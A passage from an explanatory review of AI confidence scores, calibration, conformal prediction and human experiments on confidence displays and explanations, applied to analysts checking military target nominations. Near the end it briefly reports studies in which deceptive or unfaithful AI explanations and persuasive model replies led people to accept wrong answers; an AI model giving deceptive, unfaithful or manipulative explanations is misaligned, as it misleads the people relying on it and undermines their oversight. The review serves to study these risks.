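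Both figures are one officer's spoken recollection, and the phrase "maybe about" suggests they were rounded. Defense One doesn't give the number of images or explain how the testers measured accuracy. The angle and the number of missiles changed together, so we can't tell how much each affected accuracy. Later retellings have also overstated the result. Military Times writes that the program scored 25 percent "in real conditions", whereas Defense One describes only a test with data from a different sensor.

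Simpson blamed the training data. That is plausible, because a missile on its launcher has a quite different outline from the side than from overhead. It isn't known whether the program's wrong outputs scored lower than its right ones. If they did, an analyst could still have used the scores to decide what to check first, even though they were badly calibrated.

### When the scene changes

Researchers use the term "distribution shift" for such a change between the data used in development and the data encountered in use. Temperature scaling does not protect against it, because developers choose *T* using the development data. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues explicitly assume that training, validation and test images all come from the same distribution.

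Weather alone can break that assumption. *Lean Learning Beyond Clouds* (2026) found that several models for classifying land in combined optical and radar satellite images were overconfident in the cloudy parts. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026), a review of earlier experiments, reports that recalibration can repair a detector's scores in fog while its accuracy continues to fall. A detector's confidence can also change with the background, as it did when Zhang and Su moved the same people onto different thermal backgrounds. Warm pavement and vehicles can look much like a person at low resolution.

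Unfamiliar vehicles are a more serious problem for target nomination. In *Adaptive Residual Transformation for Enhanced Feature-Based OOD Detection in SAR Imagery*, Lee and Kim (2024) trained a network on five of the ten vehicle types in MSTAR and tested it on all ten. When it had learned a howitzer, an infantry fighting vehicle and three other armoured vehicles, its highest softmax scores separated these fairly well from the five types it had never seen. When it was trained on the other five instead (two tanks, an anti-aircraft gun, a truck and a bulldozer), the scores for known and unknown vehicles overlapped much more, although the best cut-off hardly changed. A threshold that rejects one set of unknown vehicles may therefore accept another, and a test using only the first set would not reveal the problem.

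In *The Comparability of Model Fusion to Measured Data in Confuser Rejection*, Flynn, Ebersole and Zelnio (2025) tried to train networks to reject "confusers", vehicles that are not among the targets of interest. Real radar images are expensive, so they trained mainly on simulated ones. They trained the networks on ten target types and a few confusers to be treated as unknown, then tested them on confusers absent from training. They separated targets from confusers by the strength of the network's internal response instead of the softmax score.

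| Training images | Networks | Targets labelled correctly | AUROC, targets against confusers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated only | 1 | 43% | 0.82 |
| Simulated only | 25, averaged | 35% | 0.80 |
| Simulated plus 250 real | 1 | 86% | 0.91 |
| Simulated plus 250 real | 25, averaged | 92% | 0.95 |

Training on a modest number of real images helped a great deal. Averaging 25 networks helped only when they had been trained on some real images, and otherwise made results slightly worse, so agreement among networks with the same gap in their training is poor evidence that they are right. The best combination in the table was right only 74 percent of the time when confusers were counted, largely because the networks mistook many confusers for two of the target types.

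A good decoy is even harder to distinguish from a real launcher than an unfamiliar truck is. The truck may differ from a launcher in ways that a better network could detect, but the decoy's builder has tried to remove those differences. If a dummy launcher looks the same as a real one at half a metre per pixel, a high launcher score is correct given the image alone. Only information from outside the image, or an estimate of how many decoys the enemy has deployed, would justify lowering it.

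Calibration can also appear to improve because a detector has stopped reporting difficult objects. In *Assessing Calibration and Conformal Coverage of SAR Perception Models under Sim-to-Real Shift* (SAR here means search and rescue), Argüello Ron, Cruz Ulloa and colleagues tested software for rescue robots on simulated scenes and then on photographs of a real test arena. One model's ECE fell from 0.448 to 0.035, but the share of pixels it labelled also fell, from 6 percent to 1 percent, so the low error covered only a few easy patches. Temperature scaling then multiplied that model's error on real images by 18, while another recalibration method, isotonic regression, cut a different model's error by 82 percent. A developer would have to test the chosen method on real images from the new setting before trusting it.

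*An informative confidence metric for ATR*, a 2003 paper from Sandia National Laboratories, argued that image analysts need a reliability estimate with every machine declaration and that the target recognition field had largely ignored this need. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) still lists the mismatch between confidence and accuracy as a problem for future work.

### Models that combine images and text

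Vision-language models process pictures and text together, so a user can type a description of an object, such as a logging truck, that isn't on a fixed list of labels. But the score depends on the wording. *Does Your VFM Speak Plant?* (2026), which tests such detectors on plants, notes that the same object may score 0.78 with one prompt and 0.15 with another. Neither number can be a stable probability that the object is there, and a threshold chosen for one phrase may be wrong for the next.

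The widely used model CLIP is fairly well calibrated in its original form, according to *Shift-Aware Calibration for Fine-Tuned CLIP* (2025), but adapting it can make its calibration worse. *Respect Your Zero-Shot Uncertainty* (2026) tested methods that adjust CLIP to unusual pictures, such as sketches, while it is in use. One method raised average accuracy from 57 to 63 percent but also raised calibration error (ECE) from 5 to 28 percent. Temperature scaling reduced the error only to 14 percent, and the paper's own correction reduced it to 8. A buyer who compared accuracy alone would choose the adapted model and get much less reliable confidence scores.

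Chat-style models can also state their confidence in words or digits, and this figure need not be connected to a softmax. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) varied the reasoning that an open model with eight billion parameters had written before it stated its confidence. The model's stated confidence in what it had seen barely changed in 64 to 73 percent of cases, or 70 to 79 percent after training meant to improve calibration. The figure therefore often had little to do with the reasoning that preceded it. *VL-Calibration* (2026) sorted the failures of similar models and found that the main source of confident wrong answers was visual hallucination, in which a model describes details that are absent or that it has misread. Larger models may do better, but analysts need a score that flags this kind of error, such as a report of a launch tube that isn't in the picture.

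### Sets of labels instead of a single score

Conformal prediction replaces the single label with a set of labels that should include the right one at a rate the user chooses, such as 90 percent. In the simplest version, developers take *n* labelled pictures they have held back and compute 1 minus the score of the correct label for each. They sort these values from smallest to largest and use the one at position (*n* + 1) × 0.9, rounded up, as the cut-off. For a new picture, the set contains every label whose score is at least 1 minus the cut-off.

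If the cut-off is 0.85, every label that scores at least 0.15 goes into the set. After temperature scaling with a *T* of 2, the vehicle at the junction scores 0.70 as a launcher, 0.17 as a tanker truck and 0.12 as a bus, so the analyst would see "missile launcher or tanker truck". This is arguably more useful than 0.70 because it shows the analyst which alternative to rule out. *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* (2026) applies the same idea to the box, giving a range for its position.

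Pourkamali-Anaraki (2025), in *Aerial Image Classification in Scarce and Unconstrained Environments via Conformal Prediction*, tested this on frames from aerial videos of seven kinds of event, such as floods, fires and traffic collisions. Only 261 pictures were available to set the cut-off. With a target of 90 percent, the sets of labels from a small network contained the right label 91 percent of the time on average, but this fell as low as 83 percent across 50 random divisions of the data. The sets held 1.75 labels on average. For one crash that looked like a fire because of its lighting, the set contained both "fire" and "traffic collision".

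The promised rate is an average over all pictures, which matters when targets are rare. If one vehicle in ten is a launcher, a system can reach 90 percent with sets that contain the correct label for every vehicle except the launchers. It could also do well overall but fail on logging trucks, the case that produces wrong nominations. A basic conformal set cannot include a label that is missing from the system's list. *Calibrated confidences and prediction sets for open set SAR ATR* (Chakravarthy, Ashby and Zelnio, 2024) addresses prediction sets for radar images that may show unknown targets, using only a small amount of real data.

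The guarantee also assumes that new pictures come from the same distribution as those used to set the cut-off, so a change of sensor angle like the one in the Air Force test would void it. With the rescue robots, Argüello Ron and colleagues found that standard conformal prediction for one model returned every possible label for every picture, so the sets always contained the right answer but were useless. An adaptive version still produced useful sets, but it adjusts to its observed errors and so needs a steady supply of correct answers, which analysts reviewing vehicles behind enemy lines seldom get.

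## Experiments that showed people the machine's confidence

In the best case, analysts can tell from a confidence score which nominations to check, and also how much contrary evidence they need before rejecting one. Suppose software marks a vehicle "missile launcher, 0.60". If the score is calibrated, the odds that the vehicle is a launcher are 60 to 40, or 1.5 to 1. The analyst then opens a radar image of the same spot. Such images show metal under the tarpaulin for 90 percent of real launchers, but for only 20 percent of the trucks that the software mistakes for launchers. This one shows no metal. By Bayes' rule:

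odds after checking = odds from the score × (chance of this evidence if the nomination is right ÷ chance of it if the nomination is wrong)

The metal would be missing for 10 percent of launchers and 80 percent of trucks, so its absence cuts the odds of a launcher to one eighth of what they were, or 0.19 to 1. That is a 16 percent chance, so the analyst should reject the nomination.

An analyst with a rough feel for this arithmetic would reject more wrong nominations without discarding more right ones. Experiments show fairly consistently that people respond to confidence scores, but it is much less clear that the scores help them tell right advice from wrong.

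### Pilots and low-confidence advice

In an early study with a favourable result, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) gave pilots an automated aid for decisions about icing in flight. Some pilots saw a graph of the aid's confidence, which could be high, variable or low in each case, while others knew only how reliable the aid was overall. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* reports that the pilots with the graph were less prone to automation bias. But a common strategy among them was to disagree with all low-confidence advice. If such advice is right 60 times in 100, this strategy stops 40 errors but also rejects 60 correct recommendations.

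The same paper reports a larger test with 131 students, who each chose between two uncrewed vehicles for 200 missions. A simulated aid recommended one of the vehicles and was right 75 percent of the time. For about half the students, each recommendation came with a label rating the aid as "somewhat" or "highly" confident. When the aid was only somewhat confident, these students took longer to decide and rejected more of the wrong advice, but also more of the right advice. Over all their missions, they did no better than the students without labels.

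The experimenters also tested whether a low confidence score would lead people to consult an explanation when they needed one. In half the missions, the students could see a fuller account of how the aid had reached its recommendation. If low confidence had prompted them to study it, the confidence labels should have been more useful in those missions, but they had the same effect with or without the fuller account.

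### Soldiers and the answer "unknown"

Some displays give people one reliability figure for a whole class of answers instead of a score for each case. In *Combat Identification (15au)*, Bryant (2009) summarises Canadian defence research on a rifle-mounted device for telling friends from enemies. It sends a laser query, and a unit on a friendly soldier's helmet replies. If there is no reply, the device reports "unknown", which can mean an enemy, a civilian or a friend whose helmet unit has failed. The soldier must then use an imperfect signal to decide whether to treat the person as a target, much as an analyst does with a nomination.

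In a simulation of this task, Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) told half of their participants how often "unknown" meant an enemy. The other half had to estimate this from experience, which people found difficult, according to Bryant. The participants who were told the figure relied on the device more appropriately.

To judge whether people responded "appropriately", the researchers compared the criterion people used with the best possible one, which they calculated from the share of enemies and the payoff for each outcome. If four in five "unknown" soldiers are enemies and both kinds of mistake carry the same penalty, the best policy is to fire unless the soldier's appearance is more than four times as likely for a friend as for an enemy. The figure helped people choose a criterion, but this doesn't mean they became better at recognising friends.

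Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson (2011) showed people a device's reliability as either a pie chart or a mesh, and either together with the device's answer or apart from it. Bryant reports that sensitivity was higher with a graphic that broke up as reliability fell, and that people relied on the device more appropriately when its reliability and answer appeared together. The experiment compared the displays only with one another, so it doesn't show how much better any of them was than no display.

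### Calibrated scores on simulated radar images

*The Effects of Automation Expertise, System Confidence, and Image Quality on Trust* (Spain, 2009) reports an experiment closer to nomination review. The 106 participants with usable data were all students, who looked for enemy soldiers and vehicles in simulated SAR images shown for one second each. For 80 of them, a simulated system then announced that a target could be present and gave a calibrated confidence score of 25, 50 or 75 percent.

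The students who received advice had an average sensitivity (d′) of 0.29, against 0.31 for those who worked alone. They were more willing to report a target when the system's confidence score was higher. When there was no target, they reported a target 36 percent of the time at a score of 25 percent, 48 percent of the time at 50, and 63 percent of the time at 75. They were therefore least likely to catch the system's errors when its confidence was highest.

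Low scores did not reliably stop the students from accepting wrong nominations either. A student who ignored the picture and always said no at a score of 25 percent would have been wrong on 25 percent of those trials. The students were wrong on 27 percent from false alarms alone. Many wrote afterwards that they had relied on the system only at 75 percent, because they thought it was wrong at lower scores. If they had consistently acted on that belief at 25 percent, they would have made fewer mistakes.

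The comparison of sensitivities probably understates the scores' value. Spain lists average d′ values for each score at two levels of image quality. These average 0.31, almost the same as the overall figure, which suggests that the overall figure is an average of values calculated separately for each score. Such an average leaves out the benefit of saying yes more often at a score of 75 than at 25, which is the main benefit of a calibrated score. The image had also disappeared by the time the score came up, so nobody could look again after seeing a low score. An analyst who can reopen the image has a better chance of using the score well.

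The system's reputation also affected the students. Spain told half of the students who received advice that a top military research firm had built the system and that the Pentagon was using it in the Middle East. He told the other half that it came from a small technical college and had done poorly in tests. The advice was equally accurate for both groups, but those who believed they had the better system made more false alarms (51 percent against 45 percent). Analysts who are repeatedly told that their software is advanced may likewise accept more of its errors.

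### What the analyst has to know

People can learn when to trust a machine without making better decisions. *Investigating the Effects of Classification Model Error Type on Trust-relevant Criteria*, a paper Harris, Capiola and colleagues presented in 2025, cites a 2020 experiment by Zhang and colleagues as evidence that case-by-case confidence scores improve trust calibration, meaning that people trust the machine more when it is more likely to be right. But an analyst who rightly trusts a nomination scored 0.60 less than one scored 0.92 still has to decide what to do with the lower-scored nomination.

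If the analyst knows nothing that the software has not already taken into account, the evidence ratio in Bayes' rule is 1 and the odds remain those implied by the score. A nomination marked 0.60 is still more likely to be right than wrong, so an analyst who wants to be right as often as possible should accept it, as they should one marked 0.92. They may feel less sure about the 0.60, but the best decision is the same as it would have been without the score.

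The exception is when one mistake is worse than the other. If passing a wrong nomination is nine times as bad as discarding a right one, the analyst should reject everything below 0.90, and needs the scores to do so. However, the software could apply that cut-off itself. For a score to help a human reviewer do something the software cannot, the reviewer must have information the software lacks, such as a radar image the detector did not use, last week's photograph of the junction, or the knowledge that there is a sawmill down the road. Looking harder at the same 24 by 6 pixels may add little, because a truck that looks enough like a launcher to mislead the detector may well mislead the analyst too.

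People also need to combine what they know with what the machine reports, and they do this poorly. Bartlett and McCarley (2019), in *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence*, asked people whether images contained more blue dots or more orange ones. An aid that was right 93 percent of the time gave its own answer and the strength of its evidence. The participants fell well short of an ideal decision-maker, who would weigh that evidence against their own impression of the dots. They performed only as well as some of the least efficient statistical models the researchers tried. The same researchers had already compared people using 93 percent reliable aids with seven such models (Bartlett and McCarley, in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*). People may fall short because they shift their decision criterion in the direction the aid suggests, but not far enough.

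### Shading satellite images by confidence

The clearest success for displayed confidence comes from a search task. Kneusel and Mozer (2016), in *Improving Human-Machine Cooperative Visual Search With Soft Highlighting*, asked online workers to find a fast-food restaurant in greyscale satellite photographs of American towns. A neural network had estimated the probability that each small patch of a photograph contained one. Some photographs had red boxes around every place where the estimate was above 0.5. Others had red shading that was stronger where the estimate was higher. The rest had no markings.

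In the last of the satellite experiments, 90 people each searched 36 photographs. Two thirds of these contained one restaurant and the rest contained none.

| | No markings | Boxes | Graded shading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurants found | 18% | 29% | 34% |
| Sensitivity (average d′) | 2.07 | 2.45 | 2.60 |

Shading and boxes both raised sensitivity well above the level without markings. Shading's advantage over boxes was only borderline, although it was clearer in earlier experiments in which people received feedback as they searched. People with either kind of marking also did better than the network alone, which had a d′ of about 2.1 or 2.2, depending on the cut-off.

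Kneusel and Mozer think the combination worked because the people and the network had different strengths. The network examined small patches and was probably better at details such as roofs and parking lots, while the people knew that such restaurants tend to be on main roads and at junctions. The researchers note that the markings would have been unlikely to help if both had missed the same restaurants.

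Even so, people who saw markings more often reported a restaurant in photographs that had none. Shading led to no fewer of these false reports than boxes did. Sensitivity improved because people found many more restaurants, which matters less in nomination review, where the software has already found the object and the analyst has to decide whether the label is right. The searchers were also novices who found fewer than one restaurant in five unaided, and Kneusel and Mozer leave open how much experts would gain.

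The network's estimates were poorly calibrated for this use. The average photograph had six boxes but no photograph had more than one restaurant, so at least five in six boxes were wrong, even though the network had given each an estimate above 0.5. The markings still helped, because restaurants tended to get higher estimates than other places.

### Scores that mislead

Gastelum (2020) describes an experiment at Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, on how wrong machine output harms visual search. People looked for a perfect letter T with help from a simulated detector. When the image had no target but the detector marked something, people were about as accurate as they were without help, though they took 6.2 seconds instead of 5.85. When the detector missed the real target and marked something else, accuracy fell from 71 to 68 percent.

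Sandia researchers later varied the confidence values that people saw during a search. Random values probably made performance worse. Non-random values probably kept accuracy up over time better than no values did, but people did no better with appropriate values than with values biased too high or too low. This makes sense if people use scores mainly to compare objects, since inflated scores, unlike random ones, can still rank the objects correctly.

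Inflated scores do more harm when people take them literally. In the 2021 Air Force test, the program reportedly gave confidence scores of 90 percent but was right about 25 percent of the time. Suppose an analyst receives a launcher nomination marked 0.90 from such a program and again finds no metal on the radar image. If the analyst takes the score at face value, they would put the chance of a launcher at 53 percent and might well accept the nomination. If only a quarter of such nominations are real, the chance is 4 percent.

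Harris and colleagues, who include researchers at the Air Force Research Laboratory, report that in earlier experiments people did worst with image classifiers that combined low accuracy with high confidence. People also rated those classifiers the least trustworthy, so they evidently noticed a problem. But the pictures in such experiments are easy to judge by eye. Analysts who seldom learn what was on the ground would have much more trouble noticing.

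People can also misread an accurate figure, for example by mistaking a detector's hit rate for the share of its alarms that are real. In an experiment by Du and colleagues, 60 students looked for people in photographs from simulated drones while steering the drones. The less reliable of two automatic detectors had a hit rate of 87 percent, but only 54 percent of its alarms were real. One group of students learned the detectors' hit and correct rejection rates, a second learned how often an alarm or a silence was right, and a third learned only how often the detector was right overall.

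The type of figure made no detectable difference to how accurately students identified threats, or to how often they reported one because of an alarm without looking at the photographs. But when the detector was silent, students who knew how often silence meant safety checked less often and steered better than those who knew only the detector's hit and correct rejection rates. This information helped them divide their time between the two jobs, but didn't help them catch false alarms. Every group had some kind of figure, so the experiment can't show whether having one was better than having none.

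Improving the machine has had clearer benefits than describing its accuracy. Du and colleagues' students were right 84 to 86 percent of the time with the weaker detector and 90 to 91 percent with the stronger one, whichever figure they knew. Bartlett and McCarley, in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, likewise found that aids that were 85 or 96 percent reliable improved people's discrimination. Kneusel and Mozer describe a similar result for radiologists, who did better when an accurate detector marked their images but worse when a poor one did. However, much of this kind of improvement can come from the machine making fewer errors rather than from people catching a larger share of the errors it still makes.

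### Numbers, words, colours and "unknown"

Whether confidence is shown as a number or in words seems to make little difference. In one experiment, Bartlett and McCarley showed the strength of the aid's evidence as a raw value, a likelihood ratio such as 39 to 1, or a confidence rating. In another, they used words, with or without a graphic. People performed about equally well with all of these formats. The words "somewhat" and "highly" did not help the students who chose uncrewed vehicles, and percentages did not raise sensitivity in Spain's radar task. Du and colleagues' review describes a sonar experiment in which rings showed how likely each return was to be a target. The rings did not seem to improve people's ability to distinguish targets from noise.

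Splitting a yes-or-no alarm into more levels has worked better. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* cites experiments in which people handled alarms better with three levels, such as "ok", "potentially too high" and "too high", than with two. A third level helps if people could not otherwise tell weak alarms from strong ones. Replacing a score of 0.60 with "moderate" adds no information and may hide the difference between 0.60 and 0.75.

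Where confidence information appears may matter more than the units used to express it. Searchers in Gastelum's study were faster and more accurate with boxes, shading or outlines on the image than with text or a chart beside it. Participants in Neyedli and colleagues' study relied on their device more appropriately when its reliability appeared together with its answer, and Kneusel and Mozer built confidence into the image itself. An analyst with 72 seconds per decision would have to spend some of that time looking up a score in a side panel. However, strong shading on the image also draws attention to an object when the machine has chosen the wrong one.

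Harris and colleagues tested a colour code. They gave 130 online participants sets of 15 animal pictures that a simulated classifier had labelled "cat" or "dog". A green border meant the classifier's confidence was at least 80 percent, and a yellow border meant it was lower. Five labels in each set were wrong, and participants had 18 seconds to correct them. The wrong labels were on cats and dogs for half the participants, and on squirrels and other small mammals for the other half. The classifier had no category for these small mammals, so it could not have labelled them correctly.

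All the errors had yellow borders, so the display distinguished errors from correct classifications about as well as any display could. Participants still missed some, correcting an average of 4.57 errors out of five when the pictures showed mislabelled cats and dogs, and 4.25 when they showed other animals. With the other animals, they understood the classifier better and made their corrections faster. Harris and colleagues suspect that this made them complacent, but note that the difference in corrections was small and may be due to chance.

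The squirrels are like the logging truck that is missing from a detector's list of labels. Developers can have the software mark such objects "unknown" instead of choosing the nearest label, which prevents a false "missile launcher" from reaching the analyst. But an "unknown" object could still be harmless or dangerous, as with the rifle-mounted device, and an analyst who treats "unknown" as a weak form of "enemy" will make the same kind of mistake.

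### Confident errors

Some participants in Harris and colleagues' experiment checked only the yellow pictures and left the green ones to the classifier. Others didn't trust the classifier and checked everything, which one of them thought "defeats the purpose of the algorithm". Checking everything wasted time in this experiment because no green label was wrong. In target nomination, some green labels will be wrong, and people who check only the yellow ones will miss all of those errors.

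More careful reasoning doesn't fully solve this problem. Suppose the vehicle with no metal under its tarpaulin had scored 0.92 instead of 0.60. The odds from the score would be 11.5 to 1, and the radar evidence would reduce them to 1.44 to 1, a 59 percent chance of a launcher. The evidence that was enough to overturn the lower score would not overturn this one unless the analyst considered a wrong strike at least one and a half times as bad as a missed launcher. An analyst who weighs both mistakes equally and follows Bayes' rule exactly will accept the nomination, and the vehicle will be a truck in 41 of 100 such cases.

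Real people are also less likely to look for such evidence when the score is high. The students choosing uncrewed vehicles decided faster when the aid was "highly" confident, and they rejected its wrong advice less often. Attention theories predict this behavior, which is efficient on average but makes people least likely to question the errors the aid makes with high confidence.

Better scores would make confident errors rarer but wouldn't help analysts recognise those that remain. If the software had information that distinguished the logging truck from real launchers, a well-trained network would already have given the truck a lower score. A commander could order full checks on a random sample of high-scoring nominations. In a batch of 800 nominations marked 0.98, of which 16 are wrong, checking 100 at random would find about two errors. That would give a rough idea of whether the scores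 are reliable, but the other 14 or so errors would still go forward.

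## Explanations that raise acceptance of right and wrong advice alike

In many experiments, people who saw an explanation agreed with the machine more often, whether it was right or wrong, even though an explanation might help people notice an error that a high confidence score hides.

### Beer reviews, book reviews and law school questions

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, pointed out a weakness in earlier research that had found explanations helpful. In those studies the AI was better at the task than the people, so anything that led people to agree with it improved their results. In one test with fake hotel reviews, people were right 51 percent of the time alone and 75 percent with the AI's help, but the AI alone was right 87 percent of the time.

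Bansal and colleagues therefore picked examples on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Each online participant judged whether 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews were positive or negative, or answered 20 questions from a law school admission test. The AI was right about 84 percent of the reviews and 65 percent of the questions. The researchers paid a bonus for getting more than 90 percent of the reviews right, which nobody could earn by always following the AI.

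About 100 people worked under each condition.

| Condition | What people saw besides the review or question |
|---|---|
| Unaided | Nothing |
| Confidence | The AI's answer and its confidence score |
| One-sided explanation | The same, plus reasons for the AI's answer |
| Two-sided explanation | The same, plus reasons for the AI's second choice |
| Adaptive explanation | One-sided if the AI's confidence was high, two-sided if it was low |

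In the reviews, the researchers gave reasons by highlighting words selected with LIME, a standard method for estimating how much each word influenced a classifier's answer. For the law school questions, they wrote arguments of a sentence or two, including plausible arguments for wrong answers. Another group of review readers saw the adaptive version with phrases that one researcher had picked by hand.

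People working alone judged 82 percent of the beer reviews correctly. Those who saw the AI's answer and confidence score judged 89 percent correctly, which was also better than the AI. Those who also saw a one-sided explanation judged 88 percent correctly. In none of the three tasks did adding an explanation significantly improve accuracy over showing the confidence score alone. Participants rated the hand-picked phrases as more useful than the AI's highlights, but were no more accurate with them.

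The average barely moved because two changes cancelled out. With a one-sided explanation, people generally did better when the AI was right, but they did worse on beer reviews and law school questions when it was wrong. On book reviews, the explanation improved performance by 5 percent even when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suspect this happened because most of the AI's errors on book reviews were easy to spot, so participants soon learned not to trust it.

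The separate results for right and wrong advice are less certain than the overall result, because the significance tests covered overall accuracy and the AI was wrong about only eight reviews in each set.

In a pilot test, two-sided explanations increased acceptance of wrong advice less, presumably because people also saw evidence for the other answer. In the main experiment, seven of the AI's eight errors on each set of reviews had below-median confidence, so the adaptive version showed people both sides for those seven. People agreed with the AI less often on low-confidence reviews, but their final accuracy did not significantly improve. A two-sided display for target nominations would list the evidence for a logging truck beside the evidence for a launcher.

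### Written reasons from language models

Software can now attach a fluent paragraph to every nomination. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared such paragraphs with other explanations in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*. They asked 623 people without medical training to tell melanoma, a skin cancer, from harmless moles in 12 photographs each. An AI diagnosed each photograph and was right about ten of the 12. The table shows the change in people's accuracy, in percentage points, compared with their judgements without the AI.

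| What people saw | AI right | AI wrong | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and confidence score | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map of influential areas | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar pictures | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written reasons from a language model | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

When the AI was wrong, people lost the most accuracy with the written reasons, which a developer who looked only at the last column would choose. Most of that loss came from the wrong diagnosis itself, since people lost 14.6 points even without an explanation. Removing the explanations from a nomination display would therefore leave much of the problem in place.

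*When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which medical students responded in a similar way. The 257 students each chose medicines for 15 patients. For each patient, they divided 100 points among five options, saw a recommendation from the language model GPT-4o, and divided the points again. The recommendations were right 73 percent of the time, and about half the students also saw explanations for them.

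When the model was right, students who saw explanations put 93.7 percent of their points on the correct medicine, compared with 87.4 percent for students who did not. When the model was wrong, the figures were 9.4 percent with explanations and 14.3 percent without. The loss was largest among students who had first favoured the correct medicine and then received wrong advice, who kept 35.7 percent of their points on it without an explanation and 21.3 percent with one. These students were in a similar position to an analyst who rightly doubts a nomination and then reads a persuasive explanation supporting it.

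Explanations still raised overall accuracy in both medical experiments because the AI was usually right. But given how often it was right, explanations would do net harm if accepting wrong advice were more than about three and a half times as bad as rejecting right advice. That threshold is nearly the same for Khanna and colleagues' students and for Xu and colleagues' participants (comparing written reasons with the diagnosis and score alone). If analysts reacted as these people did and the software was right about as often, a commander who considered a wrong strike ten times as bad as a missed launcher would do better without such explanations.

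Khanna and colleagues also tested whether probabilities would make students more cautious. Some students saw a single recommendation, while others saw the model's top two choices with probabilities, such as "70% medication B, 30% medication A". When the advice was wrong, explanations lowered accuracy by 6.6 points with probabilities and 3.1 points without. The researchers concluded from this that probabilities made explanations more harmful, but the difference could easily be chance. Students who saw probabilities also did better on wrong advice than those who didn't, both with explanations (11.6 percent against 7.3) and without (18.2 percent against 10.4). Part of this advantage may have come from seeing a second option, which could have been the correct medicine.

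Even a neutral explanation can make people agree with an AI more often. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, asked 320 people to predict adults' income or school pupils' exam success from short descriptions. They saw GPT-4o's prediction either alone or with a neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. Accuracy did not differ detectably between the groups. People followed the AI significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with none, but the extremely persuasive version did not increase agreement further.

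Marusich, who works at the US Army Research Laboratory, and her colleagues then separated right predictions from wrong ones and found that much of the increase in agreement came from the wrong ones. They label this analysis exploratory, so it supports the earlier findings but is not a strong independent test. Their participants also learned after each decision whether they had been right, feedback that analysts seldom get.

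In experiments by Cohen, Kraus and colleagues, people caught 16.2 percent of an AI's mistakes when they saw its explanation and 37.5 percent when they saw its estimated probability of being right (SmarterArticles, *When AI Should Not Explain Itself*, 2026). The original paper presented this as a "Persuasion Paradox", and the comparison has been widely repeated. A revision in August 2026 kept both figures but reported that the differences among the four kinds of support were not statistically significant (p = 0.055). The result narrowly missed the usual cut-off of 0.05, so it is still some evidence that explanations make errors harder to catch, but it does not settle the matter.

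### The experiment behind the 2026 press reports

In August and September 2026, business publications reported that AI explanations weaken independent judgement. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, and Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment* both describe an experiment with 228 evaluators. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) reported the experiment in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*.

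The evaluators screened 48 proposals submitted to MIT Solve, a competition for ventures that address social problems. Some worked alone, some saw a language model's recommendation to pass or reject each proposal, and the rest saw the recommendation with written reasons. The researchers compared the evaluators' 3,002 decisions with the judgement of an expert panel.

Explanations did the most harm when the model wrongly recommended rejecting a good proposal. Charles Ayoubi, one of the researchers, said in ESSEC Knowledge's *The Human-AI Oversight Paradox* that evaluators overrode such recommendations 80 percent of the time when they saw no explanation and 40 percent when they saw one. Okoone puts overall agreement at roughly 75 percent with or without explanations, compared with 54 percent for people working alone.

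The paper's conclusions changed between versions. In the 2025 abstract, evaluators who received AI recommendations did better than those working alone, and adding written reasons brought no further improvement. In the later text that Wright quotes, recommendations alone improved decisions but recommendations with reasons did not. In both versions, the reasons increased compliance without improving decisions. In this experiment, a recommendation was "wrong" if the expert panel disagreed with it, which is a looser standard than finding a logging truck where the software reported a launcher.

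The effect may also be weaker for target nominations. Evaluators followed the model's advice especially often when it gave reasons to reject something, which was the cautious choice because it committed no money. A nomination comes with reasons to accept, but rejecting it is still the cautious choice for an analyst who fears a wrongful strike.

### Wrong reasons and unfaithful ones

An explanation can be wrong even when the advice is right. In *Don't Be Fooled*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025) had 160 people identify the architectural styles of buildings. Participants received no help, correct AI advice alone, or correct AI advice with either a correct or an incorrect explanation. Those given incorrect explanations performed worse, both with the AI's help and afterwards when they classified buildings on their own. They also described flawed ways of telling the styles apart.

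Analysts could pick up false rules in the same way. Suppose the software correctly identifies a launcher but attributes the label to a shadow that any long truck would cast. Since the nomination is right, nobody has much reason to correct the explanation, and the analyst may start to look for that shadow in later images. The analyst could then accept a logging truck as a launcher.

Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues also summarise a 2024 experiment by Morrison and colleagues on identifying birds, in which incorrect explanations led people who knew little about birds to rely on the AI when they should not have. Deliberately false explanations can be persuasive too, according to *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), an MIT study in which people rated the accuracy of statements with an AI's help.

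A language model's explanation can also be unfaithful, meaning that the reasons it gives differ from the process that produced the answer. Similarly, the open model described earlier often stated the same confidence after researchers had changed its reasoning. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, an image classifier chose between melanoma and mole, and a different model, GPT-4V, then wrote reasons for that choice. GPT-4V had no direct way to report why the classifier had chosen that label.

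The written reasons in that experiment presented ambiguous features as support for the diagnosis more often than they included invented symptoms, which were rare. When the classifier mistook an unusual mole for melanoma, for example, the written reason was that one half did not match the other. Similarly, a model's explanation for labeling a logging truck a "missile launcher" could cite the truck's long chassis and cylindrical load.

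Making the explanation faithful would not necessarily solve this. If the cylindrical load did raise the detector's score, a faithful explanation would mention it, and an analyst might find that explanation just as convincing. The analyst needs some sign that the detector has failed, and a faithful explanation may not provide one, although it helps a developer find out why the failure happened.

Questioning the model may not provide that sign either. In a study described by MIT Sloan, 72 consultants used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictional company's clothing brands deserved investment. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts, many of them asking the model to clarify or justify its suggestions, and catalogued the persuasive tactics in its replies. An analyst who asks the same model "are you sure?" likewise gains no independent evidence, because the answer comes from the source of the error.

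### Why people agree more

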